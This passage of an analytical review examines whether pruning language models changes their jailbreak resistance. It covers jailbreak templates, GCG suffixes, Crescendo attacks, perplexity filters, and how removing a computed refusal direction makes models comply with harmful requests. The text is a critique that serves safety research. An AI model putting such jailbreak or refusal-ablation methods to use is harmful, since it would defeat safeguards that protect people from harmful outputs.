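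Another possibility is that pruning damages predictions of any unusual text more than predictions of ordinary text. The team didn't test harmless prompts with equally odd wording, which would have helped distinguish these explanations. The 20% model's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text was also about 3% higher than the dense model's.

High perplexity doesn't make a model refuse, either. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 kinds of attack on 59 small dense models. GCG's suffixes often worked without a filter, but an external filter that blocked high-perplexity passages cut their success rate to nearly zero.

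Hasan and colleagues used linear regression to test whether Wanda can improve predictions in a much simpler model. They generated correlated input features, fitted the model to 1,000 examples, removed the 30% of coefficients with the lowest Wanda scores, and measured the squared error on new data. They repeated this 60 times in each of 12 settings. These two settings differ only in the amount of noise in the target.

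| Features | Noise | Error before pruning | Error after pruning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.48 | 1.45 | −2.0% |
| 20 | 0.6 | 2.50 | 2.56 | +2.4% |

Error fell in 11 of the 12 settings, and nine of those reductions were statistically significant. But the largest was 2.0%, and with 200 features none reached 0.1%. In the remaining setting, error rose by more than it fell in any other.

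The errors are also hard to reconcile with the described set-up. With 20 features and noise of 0.2, the expected squared error before pruning should be

0.2² × (1 + 20/979) ≈ 0.041

however strongly the features are correlated. The table in the paper gives 1.48 for one degree of correlation and 3.52 for another. The team may have scaled the errors, or the experiment may have differed from its description. In any case, a linear model has no attention, refusals or jailbreak templates, so the exercise shows at most that Wanda can sometimes reduce overfitting.

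### Does pruning damage the refusal direction?

If refusal depends heavily on a small set of weights, as Wei and colleagues found in 2024, pruning could weaken refusal by removing some of those weights. Chhabra and Khalili looked for damage to the refusal direction.

They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. They averaged these numbers separately for harmful and harmless instructions, at each layer and each token position after the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

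r = average on harmful instructions − average on harmless instructions

This gives one candidate direction for every combination of layer and position. Chhabra and Khalili chose the most effective candidate using 32 further instructions of each kind. Removing a good refusal direction from the activations makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The original selection method, from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, also rejects a candidate if removing it changes too much of the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

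They then compared the directions before and after compression using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Each pruned model had 50% of its linear weights removed.

| Model and compression | Cosine similarity | Layer before and after | Same token position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Wanda on refusals | 0.35 | 14, 12 | No |
| Llama-2, Wanda on ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 14, 14 | No |
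| Llama-2, magnitude | 0.34 | 14, 12 | No |
| Llama-2, quantization | 0.996 | 14, 14 | Yes |
| Llama-3, Wanda on refusals | 0.73 | 12, 13 | No |
| Llama-3, Wanda on ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 12, 12 | Yes |
| Llama-3, quantization | 0.99 | 12, 12 | Yes |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this shift explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones. But for four of the five pruned models, the direction came from a different token position than the original model's, and for three of those it also came from a different layer. Directions from different positions or layers may not be parallel even within the same dense model, so some of the apparent shift could come from which candidate was selected. A small change in the candidates' scores might be enough to change that selection.

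A fairer comparison would take the dense and pruned models' directions from the same layer and position. Only one pruned model meets that condition, Llama-3 after Wanda with ordinary instructions, and its similarity was 0.90. This is clearly below the 0.99 for quantization, so heavy pruning probably moves the direction, but perhaps much less than the lowest similarities suggest.

### A larger shift didn't mean less safety

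Models whose directions moved further were not always easier to jailbreak, although they should have been if the shift caused the loss of safety. In both Llama models, calibrating on refusals moved the direction further than calibrating on ordinary instructions, yet adversarial suffixes succeeded less often. In Llama-2, magnitude pruning and refusal-calibrated Wanda moved the direction almost equally far, as measured by cosine similarity, but suffixes worked nearly three times as often after magnitude pruning.

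A refusal direction can also still control refusal after pruning rotates it. Removing the new directions from the pruned models greatly increased attack success, and adding them made the models refuse harmless requests. Cosine similarity ignores how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are along the direction, which may matter more. If pruning halved that distance without rotating the direction, the similarity would still be 1, but the model would have a weaker signal for telling them apart.

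Chhabra and Khalili tried to repair the pruned models by amplifying one layer's output along the original refusal direction. Attack success fell in 16 of 20 comparisons, rose in one and stayed the same in three. At least one of the reductions seems to be an error, since they report an 18.4% fall for a Llama-3 model that had failed on only one of 100 direct requests.

Most of the reductions suggest that the original direction still influences refusal after pruning. But they don't show that pruning had reduced safety by moving that direction, because amplifying a refusal direction might make any model refuse more, and Chhabra and Khalili didn't apply the repair to the dense models. They also didn't test for over-refusal.

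One direction may not capture all refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a safety-related direction from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models nearly eliminated refusals on two kinds of safety test. The models still refused about 30 to 50% of the prompts they should have declined in the non-safety categories of a third test set. A single direction may therefore be a reasonable guide to refusal of plainly harmful requests but a poor guide to borderline cases.

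All of these measurements in pruned models were made at 50% sparsity. Nobody seems to have published the refusal direction of a chat model with 20 or 30% of its attention weights removed, so we don't know whether the direction had begun to change when Llama-2 Chat's resistance peaked.

### Could lost ability look like resistance?

A model that can't follow a role-play or decode a disguised request may be hard to jailbreak for reasons unrelated to safety. The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' tests of small dense models. MobiLlama-0.5B complied with 53% of direct harmful requests but only 2% of the same requests when they were placed in hand-written jailbreak templates. It complied with 1% under Crescendo, an attack that leads up to the request over several turns.

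To find out why, Wang and colleagues used another model to rate how relevant each answer was to the harmful request. The families that seemed to resist complex attacks better than direct requests gave the least relevant answers, and the relevance of their answers dropped most between direct requests and jailbreaks. Across the 59 models, direct requests tended to succeed less often against models that scored higher on academic questions (a rank correlation of −0.71), but Crescendo attacks tended to succeed more often (+0.54). More capable models were apparently better both at refusing direct requests and at following the complex prompts used in jailbreaks.

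None of these models was a pruned copy of another, and they differed in size and training. Still, pruning does reduce the ability to follow instructions. Von Rad and colleagues tested this with IFBench, which checks whether answers satisfy specific constraints. Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.3% before pruning and 12.3% after Wanda pruned it in the 2:4 pattern. It kept 44% of its original score, compared with 61% of its average score on knowledge tests. Their jailbreak scores are too suspect to show whether this loss increased resistance.

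They also pruned only the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B, removing 9.62% of the weights overall. This is half of the attention weights, which make up about 19% of the model's linear weights. The model kept 93% of its knowledge score but only 28% of its instruction-following score. In the main experiment, pruning half the weights in every linear layer, attention included, left 73% of the instruction-following score. It would be strange if removing far more weights did so much less damage, so the two experiments may have used different models or settings. If the attention-only result is reliable, it would strongly support lost ability as an explanation for Hasan and colleagues' result.

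The simplest version of this explanation can't account for Hasan and colleagues' result, because their judge counted nonsense as a successful jailbreak. Their capability tests showed little damage at 20% sparsity, but none measured whether the model could stay in a role or follow rules about the form of its answer.

A pruned model could still be ignoring the template and treating the prompt as a plain harmful request. It would then usually refuse, and the judge would correctly record a refusal. If Llama-2 Chat ignored the AIM template most of the time at 20% sparsity, that would explain why its refusal rate for AIM prompts rose almost to the rate for direct requests.

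The other templates fit this explanation less well. At 20% sparsity, refusals hardly rose for GAME or TOMNJERRY, although a model that was losing the ability to follow instructions should struggle most with complex templates like these. In the KEVIN example, the pruned model also stayed in character while refusing. Lost ability therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gain in resistance under light pruning, though it could matter much more at 50% sparsity.

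### Can the explanations combine into a rise and a fall?

These effects could produce a peak in resistance if they grew at different rates. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds only when the template keeps the model from treating the prompt as a plain request and the model then fails to refuse. Sharper attention or weaker instruction-following would make the first step less likely, and damage to refusal would make the second more likely.

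| | Template works | Model then fails to refuse | Jailbreak succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Light pruning | 65% | 52% | 34% |
| Heavier pruning | 55% | 80% | 44% |

Resistance rises at first because the template works less often, then falls once the damage to refusal outweighs that benefit. But this explanation could fit almost any rise and fall, so the fact that it fits is very weak evidence for it.

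Damaged refusal also doesn't easily explain the results for direct requests. It should make a model answer more of them, but at 30% sparsity Llama-2 Chat still refused them about as often as before pruning. Perhaps the model normally refuses direct requests by a wide margin, so mild damage first shows up in prompts where refusal is already uncertain. The January results offer some support for this. At 30% sparsity, refusals dropped sharply only for GAME and TOMNJERRY, which were also the two templates in the table that the dense model refused least often. Vague answers may account for part of that drop, though.

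Pruning might also make a model more likely to refuse requests of every kind. In Kaya's quantization experiment, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B resisted more jailbreaks but also refused more harmless requests with similar wording. The explanations imply different results for three kinds of prompt.

| Effect of pruning | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts | Harmless requests in jailbreak templates |
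|---|---|---|---|
| Attention focuses on the request | Little change | More refusals | Little change |
| Refusal is damaged | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | No more refusals |
| The model follows templates less well | Little change | More refusals or irrelevant answers | Role or format often ignored |
| The model leans towards refusing | More refusals | More refusals | More refusals |

At 20% sparsity, Llama-2 Chat refused more jailbreak prompts than the unpruned model, and also eight more of the direct requests. A general shift towards refusing explains this slightly better than focused attention does, though a change of eight could be chance. Hasan and colleagues didn't put harmless requests into their templates, which is the test on which the predictions differ most. Focused attention has the best experimental support as a way to resist jailbreaks, but the evidence that pruning produces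 it comes from a single model.
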